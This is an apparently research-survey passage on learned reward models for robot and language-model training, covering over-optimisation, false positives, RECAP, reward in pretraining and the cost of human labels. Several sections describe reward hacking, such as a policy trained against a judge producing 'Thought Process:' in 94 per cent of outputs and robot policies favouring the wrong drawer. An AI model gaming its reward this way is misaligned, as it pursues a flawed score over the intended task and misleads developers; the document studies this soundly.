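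The check gave the right prediction in all nine studies of this kind, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. The check used 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real robot, a person could label videos of the check's rollouts by hand.

A developer must still decide in advance which failure to look for. The check gives no information about behaviour that the starting policy never produces, and the average scores can be misleading under strong optimisation. The nine studies covered only two tasks, each with policies built for that task, so the check has not been tested on a general-purpose policy with hundreds of possible mistakes.

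### Editing the frames that the judge scores

Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated rollout, the system returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the frames again and scores them with the same Robometer. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, and the instruction didn't name that drawer, the new frames show it closed and the arm gets no credit for opening it.

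This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19 and left successes near 0.61. With policies trained on the new reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measurement. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and no wrong stacks remained. The drawer policies also worked on the physical robot, where wrong-object failures were 10.8 per cent instead of 24.2.

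Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects back did not help. A simpler rule that gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre did not help either. Nearly all successful rollouts nudged another drawer that far, and training on the rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair depends on a simulator that can restore and move every object, so it doesn't work for scoring ordinary videos from a real kitchen. It also hides side effects. If the arm knocked over a glass that the instruction did not mention, the edited frames would show the glass upright. Nor does the repair fix errors that involve the named object, such as a cup hanging just in front of the shelf.

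Labels offer another solution where they are available. In the second drawer study, a small, specialised classifier trained on 384 labelled rollouts raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Robometer, the general model, raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. On this one task, multiplying the two rewards did no better than using the classifier alone.

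### When the true goal declines

The better-known form of over-optimisation is easier to notice because performance on the true goal gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on preference labels from the large model, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then fell.

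They described the true reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

true reward = d(a − b log d)

and for choosing the best of n answers, it was

true reward = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The second curve peaks at d = a/2b and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers fitted it to choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

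Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the safe distance from the starting policy must also depend on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

Random noise in the scores cannot easily explain the decline. If the measured reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then the true reward rises on average by half as much as the measured reward and never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have some other structure, such as the reward model systematically overrating certain behaviour.

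They also found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping, because the policy stopped earlier on the same curve. Early stopping is useful when success peaks and then declines. In the second drawer study, success had no such peak, and it rose together with wrong-object failures at every measured stage of training. Success had risen by 3.1 points and wrong-object failures by 2.0 points halfway through training, and by 8.4 and 3.8 points respectively at the end.

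The same reward model can produce both patterns. In smaller experiments, Luo and colleagues kept the drawer policy fixed and trained only a selector, which chose among 24 sequences of random noise that the policy used to generate movements. The selector could concentrate on whichever sequence scored best. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Across 26 combinations of task, reward and training run, the reweighting formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes in wrong-object failures.

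A reward model that passes thorough tests on existing rollouts can still produce a poor policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) showed that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret, where regret is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy.

Suppose a reward model scores everything correctly except one kind of failure, which occurs once in 1,000 rollouts and which it scores slightly above a real success. Its average error on those rollouts is about 0.001, but a policy that maximises the score with no KL penalty will produce that failure every time. That shift requires a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9, from the original policy. A strong enough penalty therefore prevents it, but also limits how far the policy can improve.

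### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

A reward model can err by rewarding a failure or by withholding reward from a success. Lee and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. It gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air, and only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer.

False positives are more worrying than false negatives because a robot that misses the reward for one success can still learn the task from other successes, whereas a false positive rewards it for doing something else. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, tested this by randomly flipping some of the rewards given to a simulated arm that had to reach a point. The arm still learned when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance dropped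 sharply as false positives increased.

They then designed a reward that could not produce false positives, because it gave a positive signal only when the camera image exactly matched the goal image. Such a match almost never occurs, so during training they treated images the robot had already reached as goals, as hindsight experience replay does. The results were comparable to those from a reward based on the true positions of objects.

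*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also found that extra rewards did more harm than missing ones, in tests with agents in three game-like worlds. One group of agents lost the reward at a share of the places where they should have received it. Another group received all the correct rewards, plus a small one-off reward at the same share of locations on the map.

The researchers found many such false positives when they used the similarity between an instruction and the agent's behaviour as a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward for falling off cliffs. Across the three worlds, agents with these rewards scored on average 41 to 49 per cent below agents that earned only an intrinsic reward for exploring.

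To fix this, they gave the reward only once, when the similarity passed a high threshold, and reduced it for instructions that the model classified as fulfilled too often. This improved one reward model's results by 67 per cent on average and another's by 22 per cent, although the full method made both worse in one of the three worlds. Combining this reward with the exploration reward worked best in Montezuma's Revenge, probably because a reward given so cautiously is also sparse.

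These comparisons don't prove that a false positive is worse than a false negative because, as with success detectors, equal error rates produce far more false positives than false negatives when successes are rare. Huang and colleagues compared false positives on a share of the whole map with false negatives on a share of the few rewarded places.

Experiments on language models that write code show a smaller difference between the effects of false positives and false negatives. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested random errors at many combinations of the two rates. The best score during training was 0.896 with 5 per cent false positives and 50 per cent false negatives, and 0.878 with the rates reversed. Nearly all of these results come from single runs, and the paper concludes that they don't show which error is worse in general. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) kept the sum of the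 two rates fixed. Its models finished with a score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors. False positives are probably somewhat worse on average, but how much worse depends on the task and on how often the policy fails.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

It matters more whether the policy can cause the error. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of language models whose rewards come from automatic checkers. They call an error random if, given whether the answer is right or wrong, nothing else about it affects the chance of a mistake. Let FP be the share of failures that the checker rewards and FN the share of successes that it rejects. A success then earns 1 − FN on average and a failure earns FP, so the gap between them is

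J = 1 − FP − FN

Random errors shrink the gap in average reward between success and failure, but they do not change which behaviour earns more as long as J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is positive. With 10 per cent false positives and 20 per cent false negatives, successes earn 0.8 on average and failures 0.1, so 70 per cent of the gap remains. The best success detector on FailBench has a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which corresponds to a J of 0.54. If its mistakes were random, a policy could still learn from it, but more slowly.

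Some language models tolerate a lot of random error in the reward. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards it reached 75.9 per cent. But another model collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed, so J alone does not determine the outcome.

Systematic errors can do far more damage. In a controlled test on arithmetic problems, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. When the checker instead wrongly rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3 per cent. The loss of accuracy depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model produced it before training. A trigger that worked only half the time did not bring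 enough extra reward for the model to adopt it.

The same thing happens with real judges. One language-model judge tended to approve answers that began like reasoning, and after a policy was trained against it, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Robot reward models also make systematic mistakes. Robometer reliably rewarded opening the upper drawer, which was the wrong object, and the starting policy already made this mistake in 14 per cent of attempts. FailBench's figure of 0.77 is likewise a poor guide to how a policy would behave after training, because the detectors' mistakes cluster in certain situations, such as when a peg is nearly in its hole.

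The reward's accuracy can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that correctly rejected 68 per cent of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a strong one. Unlike VICE's classifier, a frozen judge cannot adapt to such changes.

### Scoring the policy with other judges

Wan and colleagues suggest a way to see whether a gain is real. Developers would score the policy before and after training with the reward model used in training and with a panel of other judges that played no part in it. They would then calculate

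panel's gain / training reward's gain

A ratio near 1 means the policy also improves on the other judges' scores. A ratio near 0 means those scores show no improvement, and a negative ratio means they get worse. In a literature search that ended in July 2026, Wan and colleagues found that robotics researchers had hardly begun to measure how reliable learned judges remain when policies train against them.

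This test works only if the judges make different mistakes. On the starting drawer policy, RoboReward gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A panel containing RoboReward would therefore have given high scores to many of the mistakes that Robometer rewarded. Adding more judges may not solve this. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Luo and colleagues could detect the problem because the simulator recorded which drawer had moved. On the real robot, they had to measure how far each drawer opened.

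## Where have these rewards been used in pretraining, and with what result?

The policies in the drawer experiments learned by imitation first and were trained with the reward only afterwards, which is the usual order. A few projects have used a reward earlier, while the agent is still learning many tasks at once. Most of them use it only to choose which recordings the policy copies or to label the recordings for training. Researchers have rarely pretrained a policy by trial and error against a general reward.

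### Choosing which recordings to copy

The mildest way to use a reward is to select the data for imitation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes filtering and weighting as ways to turn reinforcement learning into a kind of imitation learning. Both add a weight w to the usual loss:

loss = −average of w × log π(a|o)

If w is always 1, this is plain behavioural cloning. Filtering sets w to 1 for recordings that score above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Weighting also allows values in between.

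*WARP-RM* (Yu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) trained a progress score on successful demonstrations, without human labels. The score turns strongly negative when the robot drops a shirt and stays near zero when it stalls, so training can give less weight to the bad moments in a demonstration that ends well. In 512 simulated scenes, a policy trained on the selected data handled 290 bottles an hour, compared with 237 for plain imitation and 271 for another selection method. Both selection methods kept 31.5 per cent of the data. The researchers had deliberately built training sets of varying quality, treating long recordings as poor ones. Selection would therefore help less with a cleaner collection.

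*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) found that selecting demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality sometimes produced worse policies than selecting them at random. Its method, Cupid, trains a policy on the demonstrations, runs it on the task, and then selects demonstrations by their estimated effect on the return of those rollouts. This requires someone to score the rollouts.

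Filtering works on a robot's own attempts too. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots practised a task together after initial training on demonstrations and human corrections. Operators labelled each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene, and the policy copied only the successes. Failures determined which successes it copied most often. For each failure, the system took up to three seconds of video from just before the attempt ended and typically retrieved the ten most similar stretches from successful attempts, based on camera images and joint positions. Success at packaging a phone rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, measured in 120 attempts on robots that had collected none of the training data. This was post-training on one task, but the same filter could be applied to pretraining data with success labels.

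Filtering may be a weak way to use those labels when an agent has many tasks to learn. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, let pretrained policies practise many tasks at once and compared three ways of learning from the results:

- **Filtering:** fine-tune the policy on its successful attempts.
- **Choosing actions:** leave the policy unchanged, learn a value function for actions, and carry out the best of several actions that the policy proposes.
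- **Training on values:** update the policy so that it produces actions with higher values.

With enough variety in the training tasks, all three methods somewhat improved performance on tasks the policies had not practised. The two methods with a value function helped much more than filtering, and training on values helped most. Both the number of tasks and how much their solutions differed mattered. The policies had already been pretrained by imitation, so the experiment does not test reward in pretraining itself, but it shows that what an agent learns from reward on some tasks can carry over to others, which pretraining would depend on.

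### Value functions pretrained on mixed data

Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed collection of recordings and their rewards, without new attempts. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) trained single networks of up to 80 million parameters to estimate the value of each action in 40 Atari games. Performance improved with network size and came close to human level, even when the recorded play averaged only 51 per cent of human level. A network trained to imitate the recordings would have been unlikely to do this, because most of the examples were poor. The pretrained network also learned new games faster. The experiment shows that value learning can scale across tasks, but because it used each game's own score as the reward, it does not show that a general reward can replace those scores.

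Robots have no such score, and most video doesn't record actions. V-PTR, described by Bhateja, Guo and colleagues in *Robotic Offline RL from Internet Videos via Value-Function Pre-Training* (2023), works around both problems in three stages. A network first learns from human video how close each scene is to a later goal, much as VIP does. This stage shapes only the network's representation of scenes. The network then learns which actions to take by estimating their values from recordings of many robot tasks, and finally adapts to a target task. On a real robot arm, the resulting policies performed better than those from earlier methods and were more robust to changes.

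### Pretraining on a noisy language reward

*Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (LAMP) trains a policy by trial and error on an embedding reward. Such rewards are noisy. In the paper's tests, three pretrained models scored expert demonstrations, and the scores did not rise smoothly as the task advanced. A policy trained on these scores might never learn the task, but in pretraining it only needs to try useful things.

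During pretraining, a simulated arm faces a table of random objects, usually with textures taken from real household video. For each attempt, the system picks a sentence such as "move the mug" from a varied list written by ChatGPT. R3M, a model trained on human video, scores how well the sentence explains the change from the first camera image to the current one. The reward combines this score with a curiosity reward:

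r = 0.9 × novelty + 0.1 × language score

The method measures novelty by how much several predictions of the next situation disagree. The policy receives the sentence as input, so it can respond to instructions after pretraining. For a new task, the researchers chose a sentence that roughly described it and fine-tuned the policy on a reward calculated from the simulator's true state. This fine-tuning could correct any bad habits the policy had learned from the language score.

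On unseen tasks from RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, agents pretrained with LAMP consistently learned faster than agents that started from scratch. They also learned faster than agents pretrained on novelty alone on some tasks, and about as fast on others. This second comparison isolates the effect of the language reward, so its benefit is less certain than the benefit of pretraining in general. Pretraining on the language score alone also worked well, but combining it with novelty worked best overall. Each result is an average of three runs, and every new task still needed a hand-written reward.

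### RECAP: turning a reward into an instruction

RECAP, the method behind *π\*0.6*, uses reward on a much larger scale. Its policy learns by imitation throughout, with each action labelled as better or worse than expected, and never maximises reward directly.

The labels come from a value function. RECAP gives a reward of −1 per step and a large penalty for failure, so the value at any point in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining. Amin and colleagues trained a vision-language model, smaller than the policy's, to predict this value from the camera images and the instruction. The model divides the possible returns into 201 bins and estimates a probability for each. They trained it on the returns recorded in the data, without bootstrapping, and found this simple and reliable. They also divided each task's values by the length of its longest attempts, so that short and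 long tasks share a scale from −1 to 0.

A drop in this value can reveal an early mistake. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that grasps an espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle and later cannot insert it.

RECAP then calculates an advantage for each action:

A = rewards over the next N steps + V(N steps later) − V(now)

In pretraining, N runs to the end of the recording, so the advantage is the actual return minus the predicted return. Ignoring the rescaling, if the value function predicts 60 more steps and the demonstrator finishes in 45, the advantage is −45 − (−60) = 15. In later training, N is 50 steps, or one second of movement.

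Training adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input if the advantage exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns to reproduce both kinds of action, each with its own label. When the robot is in use, the input always contains the positive label.

For example, suppose 20 per cent of demonstrators grip a cup by its side and 80 per cent by its rim, and the label is positive for 90 per cent of side grips but 15 per cent of rim grips. Positive actions then make up 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30 per cent of the data, and 0.18 / 0.30 = 60 per cent of those are side grips. A policy given the positive label should therefore choose the side grip 60 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent.

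The general form, where I stands for the positive label, is

π_new(a|o) ∝ π(a|o) × ( π(a|I, o) / π(a|o) )^β

With β = 1, this is the policy given the positive label. With β = 2, the probability of the side grip in the example would rise to 90 per cent. Training leaves out the label 30 per cent of the time, so the same network can supply the probabilities with and without it. Amin and colleagues found that a large β could make the robot's movements too aggressive, and relied mainly on the threshold instead.

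Copying only the positive actions would also give the network a target of 60 per cent side grips, but RECAP still trains on the other 70 per cent of the data, which can teach the network about objects, movements and mistakes.

Human corrections always get the positive label, on the assumption that experts correct the robot well. The value function labels the robot's own actions in the same attempt. Amin and colleagues use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find alone. They do not expect corrections to improve finer points such as speed.

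The reward plays a different part in each stage:

| Stage | Data | How actions get their labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots | The value function marks about 30% as positive |
| Fine-tuning for one task | Demonstrations of that task | All are positive |
| Practice, in one or more rounds | The earlier data plus the robot's attempts, with optional corrections | The retrained value function usually marks about 40% of the robot's actions as positive; corrections are always positive |

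After each round of practice, the researchers train again from the pretrained model, not from the latest policy, because this prevents gradual drift.

### What RECAP gained, and at which stage

Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and for folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policies succeeded in at least 90 per cent of attempts on every main task except the varied laundry, which was scored on one of its hardest items, a button-up shirt. One policy made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

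The robot improved at folding T-shirts and shorts without human corrections. Two rounds of 300 attempts raised completions per hour by 50 per cent. Assembling boxes took more data, with 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections in each round. Completions per hour fell after the first round, then reached twice the starting level after the second.

In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led to the wrong result. Success reached 97 per cent after two rounds. The paper's main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without corrections, but its appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test, so it is unclear how much of the success was due to the reward alone.

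Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with two other ways of using the same value function and data. Weighting actions by their advantage produced policies that succeeded reasonably often but were slow. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, was stable only with very small updates, which improved the policy little.

These gains come mostly from practice on individual tasks. Amin and colleagues also report that pretraining with advantage labels, followed by fine-tuning on good demonstrations, worked better than ordinary imitation in both stages. But the doubled output was measured against a policy that already had this pretraining, so it doesn't show how much the pretraining helped. The pretraining data was mostly human demonstrations, so the labels there probably separated fast work from slow work more often than success from failure.

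### What has followed RECAP

Physical Intelligence's next reward-based method, RL Token, was also used in post-training. It trains a small network to adjust a pretrained policy's actions. According to *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the method made the most precise stages of four tasks up to three times faster. After 15 minutes of practice data, half of the robot's attempts at plugging in a network cable were faster than any human demonstration.

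The company's next general model, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026), used quality labels in pretraining. The policy's input included up to three facts about each recording: its length, a quality grade from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at that moment. People supplied the grades and marked the mistakes. When the robot is in use, the policy is given a short length, grade 5 and no mistakes as input. This is the same idea as RECAP's, but these labels do not require a value function.

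The training data included failures, as well as recordings of *π\*0.6* policies practising with RECAP. A single general model trained on this data matched the separate RECAP policies on laundry, espresso and boxes, and completed more tasks per hour on the varied laundry and the boxes. Performance fell when the researchers left out either the labels or the recordings of robots acting on their own. The general model therefore learned from reward indirectly, by imitating policies that had been trained with reward.

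Another experiment compared labelling with filtering. The researchers ranked demonstrations of laundry folding by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30, 50 or 80 per cent, or on all of them. Adding the poorer demonstrations could make a model trained without labels worse, but models trained with labels kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell. This is good evidence that labels can make poor data useful in pretraining, although it comes from a single task.

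Demonstrations remain central to how Physical Intelligence's customers improve its models. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes a cycle in which developers collect demonstrations, train a model, test it and use its failures to decide what to demonstrate next.

Other groups have built on RECAP. Like RECAP, *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) turns value estimates into a text label for the policy. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) adds a world model, which predicts future situations as well as their value.

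*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the value function to change the policy more directly than RECAP does. The value function estimates how a small change to an action would alter the chance of success, and training shifts the policy's actions in the direction that raises that chance. This method can push the policy towards actions that nobody recorded, whereas RECAP can only make recorded kinds of behaviour more or less common.

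A policy pretrained by imitation first learned from stored demonstrations, old rollouts and recordings in which people had explored ways to fail. Sixteen robots then practised for four hours, with a reward of 1 for success. A single policy learned all eight tasks, with an average score of 0.95. The differences between methods were clearest on four tasks that take three to five minutes, such as making tea. Judges scored each part of these tasks as 1, 0.5 or 0.

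| Training | Average score on the long tasks |
|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.77 |
| New method, stored data only | 0.79 |
| New method, with practice | 0.91 |

The RECAP entry is a version that Wang and colleagues adapted to learn many tasks at once, so the table does not show how the original would have scored. The score of 0.79 shows that reward can improve a policy from stored data alone. Training on stored data resembles pretraining, but here it covered only the tasks on which the policy was later tested.

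### Language models: reward usually comes second

Developers of language models have far more computing power and data than robotics researchers, yet they also do most of their reward-based training after pretraining. The reward comes from human preferences or from tasks whose answers a program can check.

Human preferences can have a large effect in fine-tuning, after pretraining. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on demonstrations and human preferences. People preferred answers from a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

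Korbak, Shi and colleagues used such scores earlier, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They automatically scored the pretraining text for problems such as toxic language or leaked personal details, and marked each passage as good or bad. They trained the model on both kinds and then prompted it for the good kind, as in RECAP. This reduced unwanted output up to tenfold without harming the model's other abilities. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback. These results came from small models.

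Tasks with checkable answers don't need a learned judge. Brown's *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives three examples of such checks: comparing a numerical answer with the correct one, running tests on code, and confirming that a database ends in the right state. In DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reinforcement learning with this kind of reward raised a pretrained model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, without any demonstrations of reasoning. But Brown points out that most real tasks have no such check. For example, a program can confirm that an agent booked a flight, but not that it chose the right one.

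### Rewarding a model for predicting text

Two methods from 2025 bring reinforcement learning into pretraining by removing the need to judge a task. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (RPT), by Dong and colleagues, has a model reason before it predicts the next piece of a text, and rewards it if the prediction matches the text. Any document can therefore supply the answers. The trained model, with 14 billion parameters, predicted text about as accurately as a related model with 32 billion. Before RPT, the smaller model had already been through ordinary pretraining and learned to reason, so RPT added to pretraining rather than replacing it.

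*RLP* (Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, rewards reasoning according to how much it helps:

reward = log p(next token | text so far, reasoning) − log p(next token | text so far)

A token is a word or part of a word. If reasoning raises the probability of the correct token from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is log 2 (about 0.69). If it lowers the probability, the reward is negative. The model therefore gets graded feedback at every token, whereas RPT rewards the model only when its predicted token matches the correct one.

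RLP raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on eight mathematics and science tests by 19 per cent. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.8 to 61.3 per cent. The smaller model trained with RLP still scored higher than the version without it after both had the same post-training. RLP also starts from a model that can already predict text, and is presented as a last phase of pretraining.

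### What carries over to agents that act

Results from Korbak and colleagues and from *π0.7* show that labelling data by quality works in both fields. The reward used in RPT and RLP is harder to transfer to robots because it relies on the correct next word, which a document contains. A robot recording contains only what the demonstrator did next and what the cameras saw. Rewarding a robot for predicting the demonstrator's action is another form of imitation. Rewarding it for predicting the next image may teach it how objects move, but not which outcome was intended, such as a cup ending up on a shelf.

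Prediction can still be useful alongside a task reward. Brown describes ECHO, a method that trains an agent at a computer terminal both on its reward and on predicting the terminal's responses. His company, Prime Intellect, tested the approach and found that the results depended on the environment.

Designers can also make checkable tasks from existing work for agents that work with software. In Brown's example, the designer takes a finished change to a program, removes some of the files and keeps the tests. The agent has to restore what is missing, and the designer knows that a solution exists. The same method works in a simulator, because the designer can set the starting state and check the final one. In a real kitchen, someone would have to take a cup off the shelf before every attempt and judge afterwards whether the robot had put it back.

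## Why is it hard to use these rewards at large scale?

Putting a cup back on the table and checking where the robot left it takes only seconds, but pretraining on many tasks would require millions of attempts. One training run in the drawer experiment used 5,040 rollouts on a single task. If a person watched each rollout for 30 seconds, one pass over 1,000 such tasks would take

5,040 × 1,000 × 30 seconds = 42,000 hours

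which is a year's work for about 21 people. That pays only for yes-or-no labels. If each attempt lasts 30 seconds, the robots also need 42,000 hours, and someone has to reset the scene after every attempt.

The true figure could be lower, because an agent that learns related tasks together may need fewer attempts at each. It could also be higher, since 5,040 rollouts in the drawer experiment raised success by only 13.9 percentage points, even with the simulator's measurement as the reward.

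### Two people and twelve robots

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aimed to improve the policy more for each hour of human work. Two people supervised twelve real robots. A floor operator watched the robots, reset the scenes and pressed a key when a robot needed help. A remote operator then used a virtual-reality interface to steer that robot out of trouble. The floor operator soon learned where the policy tended to fail and could set up those situations on purpose. A small model trained on the floor operator's calls for help could also trigger a takeover request.

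The robots' unassisted attempts often mixed useful work with mistakes. A judge called VLAC-Cut divided each attempt into stretches of progress, recovery, idling and causing a failure. The policy imitated the progress and recovery stretches, as well as the human rescues. Zhai and colleagues discarded the mistakes because they found no reliable way to train their type of policy to avoid them.

| Task | Human rescues used | Success before and after | Completions per hour |
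|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a fridge | 443 | 20% → 80% | 10 → 42 |
| Load a microplate reader | 302 | 30% → 90% | 13 → 42 |
| Move four test tubes | 652 | 35% → 95% | 14 → 37 |
| Set up a magnetic stirrer | 230 | 55% → 90% | 66 → 112 |

The first three tasks took two rounds of training and the stirrer took one. In each round, the researchers also trained a policy on the rescues without the robots' own attempts. Adding the selected stretches of those attempts roughly doubled the gain in success on average and helped in all seven comparisons.

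The human work still grows with the number of tasks. The four tasks used 1,627 rescues and 457 initial demonstrations, or about 520 human recordings per task. At that rate, 1,000 tasks would need more than half a million recordings, unless what the policy learned on some tasks reduced the number needed for others. Training and testing VLAC-Cut also took a dataset of about 375,000 annotated progress points, although developers can reuse a judge once it is trained.

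### Does a cheaper verdict always mean less?

Automatic judges can remove most of the viewing time. In their September 2026 survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, Wan and colleagues argue that this saving has a price. They compare methods by availability, which covers how cheap, early and frequent a verdict is, and by credibility, which is how much a high score reveals about the task. They find that credibility falls as availability rises:

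| Source of the verdict | Availability | What a high score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Slow and expensive | The person's view of the outcome |
| A rule written in advance | Cheap once the positions of objects are known | The rule and the measurements being right |
| A trained model | Cheap enough to use on every frame | The model coping with scenes unlike its training data |
| The policy's own signals | Almost free, sometimes before the robot moves | The policy recognising its own mistakes |

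The problem is clearest in the last row. A policy may be confident because a situation looks familiar, even when it is reaching for the wrong drawer.

Simulator state checks are an exception because they take almost no compute and reliably detect whether an object has reached its target. Wan and colleagues describe SimpleVLA-RL, which used such a check as its only reward. Policies that started from one demonstration per task reached near-perfect success. MimicGen adapts a few human demonstrations to thousands of new object positions and keeps only the attempts that pass a state check.

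A dense reward, given at every step, can also be reliable. Suppose a cup must end up within 3 centimetres of a target. At every step, a program can calculate 3 minus the distance in centimetres, which gives 2 when the cup is 1 centimetre away and −7 when it is 10 centimetres away. If the program can read the distance from the simulator, this score is as exact as the final success label.

These checks are easy to run because someone has already built the scene and written the rule. A real robot has to estimate the cup's position from camera images, and the estimate can be wrong. The rule can also leave something out. Wan and colleagues report that, across benchmarks that check safety separately from success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

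Learned judges do not fit the trade-off neatly either. On RoboReward's benchmark, GPT-5 mini was more accurate than the larger GPT-5, and the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model beat both. The trade-off therefore describes broad families of methods on real robots better than it predicts which of two judges will be more reliable. The survey by Wan and colleagues also has no common measure of credibility, so it cannot show how much credibility is lost for a given saving.

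### Too few recordings of failure

Learned judges need examples of failure, but most robot recordings come from people demonstrating how to do a task. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) points out that robotics has no public stock of data comparable to the text on the internet. Each remote-controlled demonstration needs a robot and an operator, and only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. Developers who collect data for imitation have little reason to spend robot and operator time on failures.

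Suppose a judge learns from 1,000 videos of a cup on a shelf and 20 videos in which the arm barely moves. The rules "the cup is on the shelf", "the cup is at shelf height" and "the arm is raised" all separate the two groups perfectly. To learn which rule is right, the judge needs near misses, such as a video of the arm holding the cup in front of the shelf. Every task has its own near misses, and a collection of successes contains almost none.

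Artificial failures can partly make up for a shortage of real ones. Training on them made RoboReward, the reward model built by Lee and colleagues, much more accurate on its own benchmark, but many of the failures in that benchmark were also artificial.

*HELP* gives more direct evidence about real setbacks. Its benchmark has 3,515 recordings, and in one test, judges rank changes in a scene by how much progress the robot lost. A judge scores 100 per cent if it ranks every real loss above all other changes.

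| Judge | Ranking gains in progress | Ranking losses of progress |
|---|---|---|
| VLAC-Cut | 95.9% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, frames in order | 94.4% | 22.0% |
| RoboReward | 92.5% | 15.0% |
| Robometer | 93.4% | 11.5% |

The judges look almost equally good on gains, partly because gains are much more common. VLAC-Cut's advantage on losses probably comes from its training data, which included deliberate recordings of dropped objects, failed grasps and wrong choices. But the test recordings came from the same collection as its training data. On RRM-Bench-1K, VLAC-Cut detected only 27 per cent of losses of progress, so training on one set of failures may not prepare a judge to detect those in another.

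### Scores without a common scale

A policy that learns many tasks usually trains on the sum of their returns:

J = J₁ + J₂ + … + J_n

Suppose opening a drawer can earn up to 10 points and shelving a cup up to 1. Moving from failure to success then adds ten times as much to J for the drawer as for the cup. If the two tasks require conflicting changes to the policy's parameters, training will favour the drawer, even though nobody chose to prioritise it.

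Direct evidence of this effect with learned robot rewards is hard to find. The closest case is Meta-World, where new reward functions with similar maximum values more than tripled one multi-task method's success rate. The new functions also changed which behaviour was rewarded, so the gain cannot all come from the common scale. A cleaner test would multiply one task's learned reward by ten and leave everything else unchanged.

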